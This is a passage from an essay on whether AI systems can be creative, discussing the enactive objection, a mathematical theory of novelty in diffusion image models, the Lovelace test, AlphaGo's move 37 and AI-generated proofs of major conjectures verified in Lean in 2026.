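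The experiments help the argument against dualism only a little. They provide evidence about the machine's process that people can check without first deciding whether minds are physical, so premise 3 depends less on the conclusion. But a couplet about a hungry rabbit is a modest creative achievement, and a dualist can say that choosing a rhyme in advance does not require a soul.

### The enactive objection

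Enactivists would say that all these researchers are looking for creativity in the wrong place. Following a 1991 book by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, they hold that thinking is something an organism does with its body in an environment. Alva Noë, Mark Rowlands and Anthony Chemero have developed related views. On the strongest versions, we cannot separate the processes behind a mind from the organism's interactions with its surroundings, and manipulating symbols has nothing to do with thinking. No symbol system could then count as creative, whatever its internal workings. McGregor and colleagues recognised that, on this view, people who want creative machines should build something more like robots.

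They replied that enactivists had gone too far and neglected why people find the idea of an inner mental life so compelling. That may explain what would persuade an audience, but it does not show that enactivists are wrong about thinking. McGregor's 2015 argument for giving creative systems bodies was closer to the enactivist view.

The rhyme experiments provide a better reply to one part of the objection, some enactivists' doubt that internal representations are needed to explain intelligent behaviour. Researchers used a representation in Claude to predict how the line would change, and it often changed as predicted. An enactivist can answer that a language model is not a mind, so what explains its behaviour need not explain ours. The model also learned from text written by people who had bodies and had seen rabbits, so it may depend on their experience much as EMI depended on Chopin's.

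That answer is consistent, but it needs a reason why creativity in particular requires a body. The robots that Guckelsberger and colleagues described would have goals of their own because they could cease to exist, which is a plausible reason to link goals to bodies. It is less obvious that finding a good rhyme or proving a theorem requires a body that keeps interacting with the world, even if learning how to do so did. And if the enactivists are right, that doesn't support dualism, because they tie the mind to the body even more closely than most materialists do.

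## Image generators: is novelty that comes from a network's limits creative?

For some small image generators, researchers can now calculate most of a picture in advance from the random noise the generator starts with, using only the training images and a few facts about the network. The calculation also explains why the pictures are new. Their novelty is puzzling because a generator that learned its training task perfectly would only reproduce its training images.

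### From noise to an image

Stable Diffusion, DALL·E and many other image generators are diffusion models. Their makers add random noise to every pixel of a training image and train a neural network to estimate the original. They do this with many images and with every amount of noise, until nothing of the picture remains. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, and the network estimates the image underneath. The program moves each pixel slightly towards the estimate, runs the network again for a slightly lower level of noise, and continues until no noise is left. Commercial generators also use a written prompt to steer the estimates, but most research on where new images come from uses models without prompts.

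During training, the network's score depends on the squared error of its estimates, and there is an exact formula for the estimate with the smallest error. Let y be the noisy image, x₁ to xₙ the training images, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Leaving aside some rescaling, the ideal denoiser is

D(y) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where wᵢ = exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖y − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²).

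Here ‖y − xᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared pixel differences between y and xᵢ. The weight wᵢ is the probability that y started out as training image xᵢ. The ideal estimate is therefore an average of the training images, weighted by these probabilities.

Suppose the images are strips of four pixels, with −1 for black and +1 for white, and there are two training images, one all black and one all white. At σ = 1, the noisy strip is (0.9, 0.4, −0.2, 0.6). Its squared distance is 1.97 from the white strip and 8.77 from the black one, so white gets 97 per cent of the weight. The ideal estimate is about 0.94 for every pixel, including the third, which was slightly closer to black. Moving the strip towards this estimate brings it closer to the white strip, so white's weight rises further. Reducing the noise also raises white's weight. At σ = 0.5, black's weight would be only about one in 800,000 even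 for the original strip. The strip therefore ends up all white, but it would have ended up all black if its pixels had added up to less than zero.

The same feedback operates with any number of training images. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) conclude that any originality in a diffusion model's pictures must come from its failure to learn the ideal denoiser. They ask why this failure produces sensible pictures instead of rubbish.

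### Two limits and a strip of four pixels

Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli, physicists at Stanford, studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. This limits the networks in two ways:

- **Locality.** The estimate for a pixel depends only on a patch of the image around it.
- **Equivariance.** The network treats a patch in the same way wherever it is, so shifting the input shifts the output.

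Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best estimate possible under these limits. Their formula is almost the same as the ideal denoiser's, but each pixel has its own set of weights. To estimate a pixel, the formula compares the patch around it with every patch of the same size in the training images, then averages the central pixels of those patches, giving more weight to closer matches. Different parts of the picture can therefore end up matching different training images.

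With single-pixel patches, each pixel develops separately. The third pixel of the noisy strip, at −0.2, is closer to black than to white, so black gets 60 per cent of the weight. The other three are closer to white. The result is white, white, black, white, which is not a training image. Since each of the four pixels can end up either colour, the model can produce 2⁴ = 16 strips, of which 14 are new.

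Equivariance makes no difference here because the training strips look the same at every position. It does matter if the only training image is a strip with one black pixel followed by three white ones. The table gives the number of strips each model can produce, assuming a pixel shifted off one end comes back at the other.

| Limits on the model | Trained on all black and all white | Trained on black, white, white, white |
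|---|---|---|
| None (the ideal denoiser) | 2 | 1 |
| Equivariance only | 2 | 4 |
| One-pixel patches only | 16 | 1 |
| Both | 16 | 16 |

Equivariance alone lets the model move the black pixel to any of four positions. One-pixel patches alone produce nothing new from the second training set, because each position in that set has only one colour. With both limits, any pixel can be either colour.

Larger patches make the results more orderly. In Kamb and Ganguli's example, the training images are an all-black and an all-white square, and the patches are three pixels by three. A finished picture can mix the colours, but every pixel must match the majority colour of its patch. The same rule allows only six versions of the strip if the patches are three pixels long and the ends are joined. Two are the training images, and the other four each have two black pixels side by side and two white ones.

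Kamb and Ganguli call such pictures patch mosaics. The patches overlap, so each has to fit its neighbours, much as the fragments had to in Cope's music program.

### How well the theory predicts real pictures

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of convolutional network, ResNets and UNets, on small images of handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects and celebrities' faces. They gave the networks and the formula the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures using r², the share of the variation in the networks' pixel values that the formula accounts for. The median r² was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the network and the images, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

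The patches a network uses get smaller as the noise decreases, and Kamb and Ganguli calibrated the patch sizes in the formula to the trained networks, so the predictions did not come from theory alone. But a schedule of patch sizes contains very little information about any particular picture, so the close match is strong evidence that the theory describes what these networks do. Faces were a partial exception, since those the UNet generated matched the formula better without equivariance. A UNet can use the edges of an image to determine a pixel's position, which helps with these photographs because the eyes and mouths are always in similar places.

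The theory also predicts mistakes. Networks trained on images of clothing sometimes generated trousers with three legs or tops with three arms, and the formula produced the same errors from the same noise. Late in the process, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one region can turn into a leg when there are already two legs elsewhere. Kamb had suspected something like this from the extra fingers in early AI pictures. According to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity* (2025), the fingers reminded him of embryos, whose cells respond to their neighbours without a plan of the whole body.

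Many generators also have attention layers, which let distant parts of an image influence each other. For 100 pictures by one such network, the formula's median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal denoiser. In many cases the network seemed to have turned the mosaic that the formula predicted into a recognisable object. Finn, Keller and colleagues extended the theory to attention in *Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models* (2025). They think attention makes the patches consistent across the whole picture. The original theory therefore explains small convolutional networks almost fully, but only partly explains the kind that most people use. The physicist Giulio Biroli told Quanta that the theory was very important but "not the whole story".

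### Architecture, data and training time

Kamb and Ganguli attributed locality to the design of convolutional networks, but Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, attribute it to the training images. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so a pixel's neighbours are usually the most useful for estimating it. Lukoianov and colleagues found nearly the same locality in a UNet, a transformer and a simple linear denoiser. When they added a W-shaped pattern of correlations to the training images, the pixels that influenced an estimate no longer formed a compact patch. They also modified the formula for the ideal denoiser so that the weights for each pixel depend only on the pixels that are informative according to the correlations. The modified formula matched a trained network better than earlier formulas had.

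But the training images cannot be the whole explanation either. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) trained several UNets on the same 1,000 faces, changing one detail of the design at a time. The usual design for faces has three pooling layers, which widen the area that each output pixel depends on. It produced new and fairly realistic faces. With four pooling layers the network mostly copied the training images, and with two it produced badly distorted faces. Reducing the number of channels blurred the faces, even though each output pixel still depended on an area of the same size. Levine and Weiss conclude that a diffusion model succeeds only if the biases of its design suit the images. This suggests that some of the credit for good pictures belongs to the engineers who found a suitable design.

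The length of training also matters. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained UNets on sets of between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale images of faces. A network with four million parameters produced good faces after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the size of the set. Copies began to appear only after roughly 300 steps per training image, or 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and three million for 10,000. Engineers who stop training between these two points get new faces, even from a network that could have memorised the whole set. This is compatible with the other explanations. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) points out that the design determines which functions a network can represent, and training selects one of them.

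Bonnaire and colleagues also cite evidence that Stable Diffusion and DALL·E can reproduce some of their training images. So if a creator must not copy, we cannot assume that every picture these programs make meets that requirement.

The theory does not carry over neatly to every kind of diffusion model. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) derives a version for models that generate sequences of separate symbols and use noise that replaces symbols at random. When the noise hides symbols instead, the paper finds that the generation process alone, even with both limits, cannot explain what the models produce beyond their training data.

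### What Google's mathematics established

In July 2026 the design website Creative Bloq published *Google thinks maths proves its AI is genuinely creative… but is it?* The article was based on a Google blog post by the researcher Zhengdao Chen, *Towards demystifying the creativity of diffusion models* (2026). The post's claim is much weaker than the headline's, because it defines creativity as the ability to generate new data rather than just memorise the training set, and describes the work as an "initial effort".

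Chen's *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the mathematics. Its simplest case has two training points on a line, at −1 and +1. Near the end of the process, the ideal denoiser pulls everything left of zero to −1 and everything right of zero to +1. This pull reverses abruptly at zero, but neural networks tend to learn a smoother function, especially if training penalises large weights. Chen replaced the abrupt change with a gentle slope and solved the equations. Suppose the slope runs from −0.6 to 0.6 when the smoothing begins. A point at 0.3 then ends at 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, halfway between zero and the training point. A point beyond 0.6 still ends at +1, so the model still produces some copies.

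Chen proved similar results for any number of evenly spaced points on a line, including a line in a space of many dimensions. In the many-dimensional case, generated points still converge on the line but can stop between the training points. Chen also trained small networks on points from circles and curved surfaces. On the circle, the new points lay on nearly straight lines between neighbouring training points, so they formed a polygon that approximated the circle. None of the experiments used photographs, and Chen acknowledges a "vastly simplified setup".

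Chen therefore established that an imperfectly trained network can produce something new in a different way from the one Kamb and Ganguli described. In the strip example, Chen's mechanism gives strips of a single shade of grey, whereas Kamb and Ganguli's, with one-pixel patches, gives mixtures of black and white. Neither kind of novelty guarantees value. Averaging two portraits pixel by pixel, for example, usually gives a blurred double exposure. Chen hopes networks will instead move along the surface on which realistic images lie, but has shown this only for simple surfaces.

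Creative Bloq accepted the mathematics but objected to the word "creativity". It argued that interpolating between images is not the same as having something to say. Monet painted Rouen Cathedral about 30 times because he wanted to know how changing light affected it, while a diffusion model has no such reason for making a picture. Csikszentmihalyi similarly complained that BACON had no motive for studying planets. The lack of a motive is a good reason not to call the model an artist, but it leaves open whether a picture can be creative without an artist.

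With commercial generators, the person writing the prompt may also want to express something. *The Work of Art in the Age of Automated Production* divides the traditional account of making art into vision, planning and execution. People who use image generators still supply much of the vision, but they plan very differently and leave the execution to the machine, and Chen's theory covers only what the machine does.

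### Creativity, combination or error

Boden's combinational creativity joins ideas. Kamb and Ganguli use a similar term, "combinatorial creativity", for networks that combine image patches, and a patch five pixels wide is hardly an idea. The networks match patches by appearance alone, while Cope's program at least labelled each fragment with its musical function.

The number of possible combinations is also a poor measure of creativity. The 14 new strips are new to the model, but few people would value any of them. Some of the pictures of clothing are both new and good, so they would count as creative products under the standard definition. But the same process produced the three-legged trousers. In Colton's terms, the networks had skill but lacked appreciation, because they had no means of detecting which pictures had gone wrong.

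It is fair to call the third trouser leg an error, but not every new picture. The networks do fail to learn the ideal denoiser, but their makers wanted new pictures that resembled the training images, not copies of them. Those images are only a sample of the faces or clothes that exist, so a network that departs from the ideal denoiser in the right way may represent the full range better than the ideal denoiser does.

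Evidence suggests that the departures are systematic. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) found that different networks depart from the ideal denoiser in similar ways. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) compared two networks trained on sets of faces with no images in common. When the sets were large enough, both networks turned the same noise into nearly the same new face. If the new faces were random mistakes, the two networks should have produced different ones.

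This result makes the novelty look less like error, but it also makes the face less distinctive of the network that drew it, because any well-trained network might have found it. That need not count against creativity, since Newton and Leibniz arrived at calculus independently, but the process looks more like discovery than self-expression.

Benjamin Hoover, who studies diffusion models at Georgia Tech and IBM, told Quanta that human and AI creativity "may not be so different", because people and AI both assemble things from what they have encountered. People do combine half-remembered experiences, and limits on memory may help them avoid copying. But Kamb and Ganguli's evidence is about networks, and a human illustrator who draws a sixth finger can usually see the mistake.

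### The Lovelace test

Bringsjord, who had argued in 1994 that creativity requires consciousness, proposed a test for machines in 2001 with Paul Bello and David Ferrucci. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, complained that Turing's test had encouraged programmers to fool people with shallow tricks. A machine passes their alternative if it meets three conditions:

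1. It produces something that its makers did not engineer it to produce.
2. The result is not a hardware fluke but comes from a process that the machine can repeat.
3. The makers cannot explain how the machine produced it.

Before Kamb and Ganguli had their theory, one of their networks drew a new picture of a shirt. Nobody had designed that shirt, and the same noise would produce it again. Researchers could not explain why the noise had led to a new picture instead of a training image. On a natural reading of the conditions, the network met them. Once Kamb and Ganguli, who had trained the network, could derive the picture from their formula, it no longer met them, even though neither the network nor the picture had changed.

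If the test defines creativity, the better a theory explains a network's creative output, the less creative that output counts as being. The network with attention layers would have a better claim to be creative than the others simply because the formula predicts its pictures less accurately.

A defender could say that the makers always had an explanation, which is that the network had learned to remove noise from pictures of clothes. Then no diffusion model ever passed the test. But if that explanation is enough, we could also explain any painting by saying that the artist had learned to paint. The explanation is too general to account even for the pictures being new.

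Another defence is to require that the machine's work be impossible to explain *in principle*, whatever its makers know. The work would then still count as creative after someone published a paper explaining how the machine made it, but this is Hausman's standard again, and it may exclude everything people make.

Bringsjord himself seems to have a different reason for denying that neural networks are creative. In an interview with Mind Matters (2020), he agreed that surprising results from deep learning are not creativity, because engineers carefully set up the conditions in which the learning happens. That objection would apply whether or not anyone could explain the results. To defend it, he would also have to explain how engineers differ from teachers, who carefully set up the conditions in which their pupils learn.

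The test is more plausible as evidence than as a definition. If the makers cannot explain a result, they probably did not put it there deliberately, which helps to answer the Lovelace objection. But an explanation can be better evidence that they did not put it there. Kamb and Ganguli's formula derives each picture from the training images, the starting noise and the limits of the network, without requiring a programmer to have chosen the picture.

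## AlphaGo's move 37 and the AI proofs of 2026

The networks that drew three-legged trousers could not detect the mistake, so people had to decide which pictures were good. In Go and formal mathematics, a fixed procedure can do part of this judging. The rules of Go determine who has won, and a proof checker determines whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones, so the result does not depend on an audience's vote and cannot be biased by a label. But the score of a game does not show which moves deserve the credit, and a proof can be correct without anyone learning much from it, so arguments about creativity may be harder to settle than these procedures suggest.

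### How AlphaGo chose a move

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory. A typical position allows about 250 moves, and there are roughly 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so no program can examine them all. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn to use the third line for territory and the fourth for influence, and the fifth seemed too far from the edge for either. *The move that taught a machine to dream*, a web demonstration of the game, puts the probability of a human playing there at 1 in 10,000.

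The philosopher Marta Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, explains how the program worked. It had two neural networks:

- The **policy network** gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on 28.4 million positions from 160,000 games between professionals, until it predicted the expert's next move 56 per cent of the time. It then improved by playing 30 million games against earlier versions of itself.
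- The **value network** estimates who will win from a given position. It learned from 30 million positions, each taken from a different game of self-play. When DeepMind used many positions from the same game, the network memorised the outcomes and did badly on new games.

A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search combines the two. Before each real move, AlphaGo runs many simulations, each in four steps:

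1. It starts from the current position and follows the moves with the highest scores until it reaches a position it has not examined.
2. It adds that position to its tree of possibilities.
3. It evaluates the position by combining the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game played to the end.
4. It uses this evaluation to update the average value of every move on the path, and adds one to the number of times it has tried each of them.

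The score of a move in the first step is

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the move's average value so far, P is its prior probability according to the policy network, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the number of simulations from this position. The constant c sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus for moves that look promising to the policy network or that the search has neglected. It shrinks as n grows, so the search increasingly relies on Q.

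Suppose there are only two moves, a usual one with a prior probability of about 0.5 and an unusual one with a prior of 0.0001. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, and an untried move counts as 0. Let c be 5, and suppose simulations average 0.025 for the usual move and 0.1 for the unusual one.

| Simulations so far | Tries (usual / unusual) | Score of usual move | Score of unusual move | Next try |
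|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 / 0 | 0.025 + 0.248 = 0.273 | 0 + 0.005 = 0.005 | usual |
| 10,000 | 10,000 / 0 | 0.025 + 0.025 = 0.050 | 0 + 0.050 = 0.050 | unusual, just ahead |
| 10,001 | 10,000 / 1 | 0.025 + 0.025 = 0.050 | 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.125 | unusual |
| 25,000 | 10,000 / 15,000 | 0.025 + 0.040 = 0.065 | 0.1 + 0.000 = 0.100 | unusual |

For the first 10,000 simulations, the search doesn't try the unusual move, which a human would almost never choose. Once it has tried the move and got a good result, it keeps returning to that move. AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often, because an average from only a few simulations can be misleading. If the search stops at 25,000 simulations, AlphaGo plays the unusual move.

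The exploration bonus only leads the search to try the move. If the first simulation had come out at −0.1, the search would not have tried the move again until it had run about 270,000 simulations. So the search chooses a move like this because the evaluation is accurate enough to score it highly, and that evaluation came largely from games AlphaGo had played against itself.

AlphaGo's win does not prove that move 37 was good, since the program might have won with a more ordinary move. How people played afterwards is better evidence. According to Scientific American, Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves from games between 1950 and 2021 to see whether AI had led people to new strategies. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, was struck by how quickly human players had adopted the program's discoveries.

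Nobody tested Cope's music program without human examples, but AlphaGo's successor provides that test for Go. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played at random at first, and learned what worked from its own games. It won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee, so a program could play at that level without the human games AlphaGo had studied.

### Search as imagination

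Halina asks whether AlphaGo solves problems creatively by the standards that psychologists apply to animals. They look for insight, which is, by one definition, "the sudden emergence of a complete solution without trial and error". In a typical test, a raven sees food hanging from a perch on a long string. Some ravens get the food on their first attempt by pulling up a length of string, standing on it and pulling up the next. One explanation is that they have already tried out the actions in their heads.

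According to Halina, psychologists regularly treat two abilities as critical to insight. The first is building mental scenarios, and the second is a general understanding of things, such as what rigid or flexible objects can do, which an animal can apply to a new kind of problem. She thinks AlphaGo's tree search amounts to scenario building. AlphaGo can evaluate a move without playing it, drop it if the simulated games go badly, and explore moves that have never led to a win.

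Tree search can count as insight even though it consists of trial and error, because the definition is about errors in the world, and the raven may also be trying things out in its head. The number of attempts is a stronger objection. A raven presumably does not need 25,000 imagined attempts at the string, and an animal that did would seem thorough rather than insightful.

AlphaGo lacks the second ability. In Tibetan Go, a player scores extra for occupying all four corner points. A human player can adjust to this in a minute, but AlphaGo cannot play the game properly, because its networks learned which positions are valuable under one set of rules. A later program, AlphaZero, can learn chess, Go or the Japanese game shogi, but it has to learn each one from scratch.

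Halina concludes that AlphaGo's problem-solving differs from animal insight, not that AlphaGo is uncreative, and this seems right. Psychologists test whether animals can transfer a solution to new problems because a clever solution may be a routine. Betty, a captive crow, became famous for bending a wire into a hook to reach food, but researchers later found that wild crows of her species make hooked tools anyway. Move 37 was not a routine of this kind. Failure to transfer shows that an ability is narrow, and we do not usually deny that chess champions are creative at chess just because they are bad at cards.

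Halina goes further and credits AlphaGo with transformational creativity. She relies on Boden's description of a conceptual space as a disciplined way of thinking that a social group knows and values. Go players had a proverb that "the second line is the route to defeat", but AlphaGo crawled along the second line and won. It also broke off standard sequences of moves that professionals considered unfinished. Lee said the match had shown him that moves people thought creative "were actually conventional".

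AlphaGo changed how people think about Go without changing the rules of the game. It also did not abandon the Go proverbs, because it had never followed them as rules. In Wiggins's framework, people revised their search methods and their standards for judging a position, while AlphaGo searched the same space of legal moves throughout. It therefore transformed the human game by exploring. A newly discovered manuscript by an old master might have had a similar effect on players, but AlphaGo found the moves itself.

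### What people did and what Lean checked

Mathematicians have a procedure that resembles the rules of Go. They can write a proof in the language of a proof assistant, usually Lean. The assistant's kernel, a small core program, then checks every step against fixed logical rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, no matter how anyone found it. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced a series of such proofs.

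On 8 September, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which presents a solution to one of the seven problems that carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and the problem was whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. The paper presents a proof that it can when a smooth outside force is allowed to act on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026).

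OpenAI's staff chose the problem and launched the agents, which took 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to put it into Lean. The staff had also heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, which gave them a reason to think an attempt was worth funding. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, describes the quarrel that followed. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on closely related problems for almost a year, with much help from AI, and had made a breakthrough in August. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had learned from the drafts he had put into the company's coding tool, and says he got no answer about training. OpenAI denies having seen the work. Lean cannot help resolve this dispute over the proof's origins, because it only checks whether a proof is correct.

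The Lean check also did not cover the written proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a newsletter on how AI is changing science, reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one. The theorem stands, but the written proof needs to be checked separately.

In October, OpenAI published 377 results by an unreleased model. Its staff had given the model about 4,000 existing problems, and as Torres notes, most of the results came from a single prompt. People contributed very little beyond the questions. Fewer than half of the papers came with Lean code, and OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who promotes Lean, pointed out in November that nobody had yet run the strictest tests on many of the rest.

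A success rate of less than one in ten matters if we want to estimate the model's ability, just as it matters whether somebody picked EMI's best mazurkas out of a thousand. But it does not count against the successes, because a proof is just as correct however many other problems the model failed to solve.

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single line. If this conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, is true, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code with no comments. He also drafted a prose version but did not publish it, because it ran to more than 250,000 pages.

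Volunteers checked the code within days, following four questions that Buzzard had proposed the week before. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the answers:

1. **Is the formal statement the right one?** It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
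3. **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes running his own checks at the University of Waterloo. One check covered 1,484,729 declarations and found no errors.

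Alpöge did much more than prompt Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account. He says that he had the two of them combine two ideas from a simpler problem and guided them to the right setting for the real one, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. His timeline begins on 6 October with one of OpenAI's results, so the proof also built on another company's AI.

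### Is a correct proof enough?

Lean establishes that a result is correct, which in mathematics is necessary for value but far from sufficient. It would accept a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 as readily as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *After Math* (2026), a response to the Navier–Stokes result by the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, distinguishes two notions of proof. A logical proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check. An intelligible proof contains ideas that people can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. The two used to go together, because nobody could construct a very long logical proof without first having the ideas, but AI can now produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede think the AI proofs lack the intelligibility that mathematicians also want, and conclude that OpenAI had given an answer but not yet a solution.

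They acknowledge that an intelligible argument can also fall short if it conveys a grand idea without proving the result. They require a solution to be both correct and intelligible.

Buzzard gave Fortune (2026) a simple example of what understanding adds. He does not need a calculator to know that 131 × 137 is not four million, because the product of two odd numbers is never even. He understands a result when he grasps the idea well enough to work the result out again from it. By that standard, nobody understood the proof of the Riemann hypothesis when it appeared. Maier (2026) wrote in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that not even Alpöge could explain it from end to end. A person reading one line a second without sleeping would need more than six months to get through the code.

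*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, turns the objection into one about trust. A proof is supposed to give mathematicians a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word, since in principle they can check it themselves. Nobody can check 17 million lines by reading them, but anyone with enough computing power can run the checkers, and they would be misled only if several programs by different people contained the same mistake. Relying on the checkers therefore takes less trust than most mathematicians already place in colleagues when they use a theorem from outside their speciality.

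"Empty" is also too strong. Maier points out that thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis. People understand many of the proofs well, but each relied on that unproved assumption. Alpöge's code removes the assumption, even for mathematicians who never read the code.

After an AI found a counterexample to another conjecture in July, Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* quoted the mathematician Andrew Blumberg asking whether anyone would care if Moses came down from the mountain with a tablet that read "Cancer can be cured." The comparison fits an answer given without an argument. It fits the Riemann proof less well, because the code contains every step of the argument, though in a form that no mathematician can yet follow.

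People had also started to follow the proof. Within two days Rubinstein had written a 265-page working guide with several AI systems. It explains how the hypothesis follows from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen simpler statements, which it leaves unproved. A shortened version of the Lean proof appeared on 25 November. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas will take years.

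If that work succeeds, De Toffoli and Duede would presumably accept that the problem is solved, although nothing in Alpöge's code will have changed. This is the reverse of the Lovelace test, under which a machine loses credit as soon as its makers can explain what it did. De Toffoli and Duede could reply that the solution will be the new, readable proof and that the people who write it will deserve some of the credit. That is reasonable, but Claude would still have found the argument those people explain.

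Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, raised a worry that applies however we define "proof". Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that the Navier–Stokes problem has little direct practical importance, since engineers and weather forecasters already know how far they can rely on their simulations. He thought the problem mattered as a source of further advances, and feared that a solution generated mainly by AI might "contaminate" it. If mathematicians value a problem mostly for the methods they invent while trying to solve it, an answer without usable methods could leave them worse off.

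Whether this happens depends on what people do with the proofs. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed three results from the same day in November by how well people had "digested" them. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written a readable proof that the related Euler equations can break down without any outside force. Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof for Navier–Stokes was readable in principle and had a clear general strategy, but still needed a proper write-up. The Riemann proof existed only in Lean. AI had done much of the work on all three, including the readable Euler proof, so a proof found with a machine's help does not have to be unintelligible.

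This dispute is mainly about value. De Toffoli and Duede want mathematics to produce understanding, and on that view the Riemann proof was worth less when it first appeared than the press suggested. Finding it may still have taken creativity, just as an inventor's machine can be ingenious even if nobody can read the inventor's notes.

### Who asked the question

In all three cases, people had posed the problem. The Riemann proof was front-page news because mathematicians had cared about the question for more than a century and a half, not because it has 17 million lines. Some people conclude that the real creativity was in the question. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) reports that a fellow researcher told him, less than a week after the announcement, that AI cannot be creative because no AI has ever posed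 a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis.

Häggström replies that AI fails this standard almost by definition. A problem gains that kind of prestige through a social process that takes years, and the best models had been capable of independent mathematical research for less than a year. He also accuses his colleague of moving the goalposts.

The first reply is correct but does not fully answer the objection. The colleague could drop the demand for prestige and ask for a question that experts find deep when they first see it. Mathematicians make such judgements when they choose a topic for a student or referee a grant proposal. Someone could mix questions by AI with questions by mathematicians and ask specialists to rate them without telling them which were which. Low ratings for the AI questions would be some evidence for the colleague's view, though specialists can overlook a good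 question.

Anyone who used to say that AI would never prove a great theorem, and now demands that it find its own problems, can fairly be accused of moving the goalposts. But the demand is not new, since Csikszentmihalyi made it of BACON in 1988. Since the autumn, though, anyone who makes it has had to attribute more of creativity to finding problems. When programs could only rediscover old laws from prepared tables, one could believe that solving problems was the easy part. That is hard to believe about a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve since 1859.

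The demand is far too strong to apply to all creativity. Hardly any mathematician has posed a question as deep as Riemann's, and we do not call the others uncreative. Solving a hard problem also involves posing smaller ones. The Riemann code contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and somebody or something had to decide that each was worth proving. This is close to Simon's view that finding a problem is part of solving another. The proofs do not test whether an AI would choose a good research direction if nobody had given it a goal.

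### Did the proofs change mathematics?

In April 2026, before any of these results, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) argued in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* that agents built on language models cannot reach transformational creativity. They accept that such agents produce new, valuable and surprising things. But a language model is a probabilistic model of human text, and it chooses its actions by predicting what is likely to come next. The same model writes any new tools the agent makes for itself, so on their view the tools don't free the agent from its designers' assumptions.

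Franceschelli and Musolesi use three terms for what a system can do with its examples. If the examples are all points on a line between 0 and 1, finding 0.5 is interpolation and finding 2 is extrapolation. Hyperpolation is finding a point off the line, in a dimension the examples don't cover. They think that transformation requires hyperpolation and that language models can only interpolate and extrapolate. They would change their minds if agents invented something like a new programming paradigm, an unprecedented artistic style or a new non-Euclidean geometry.

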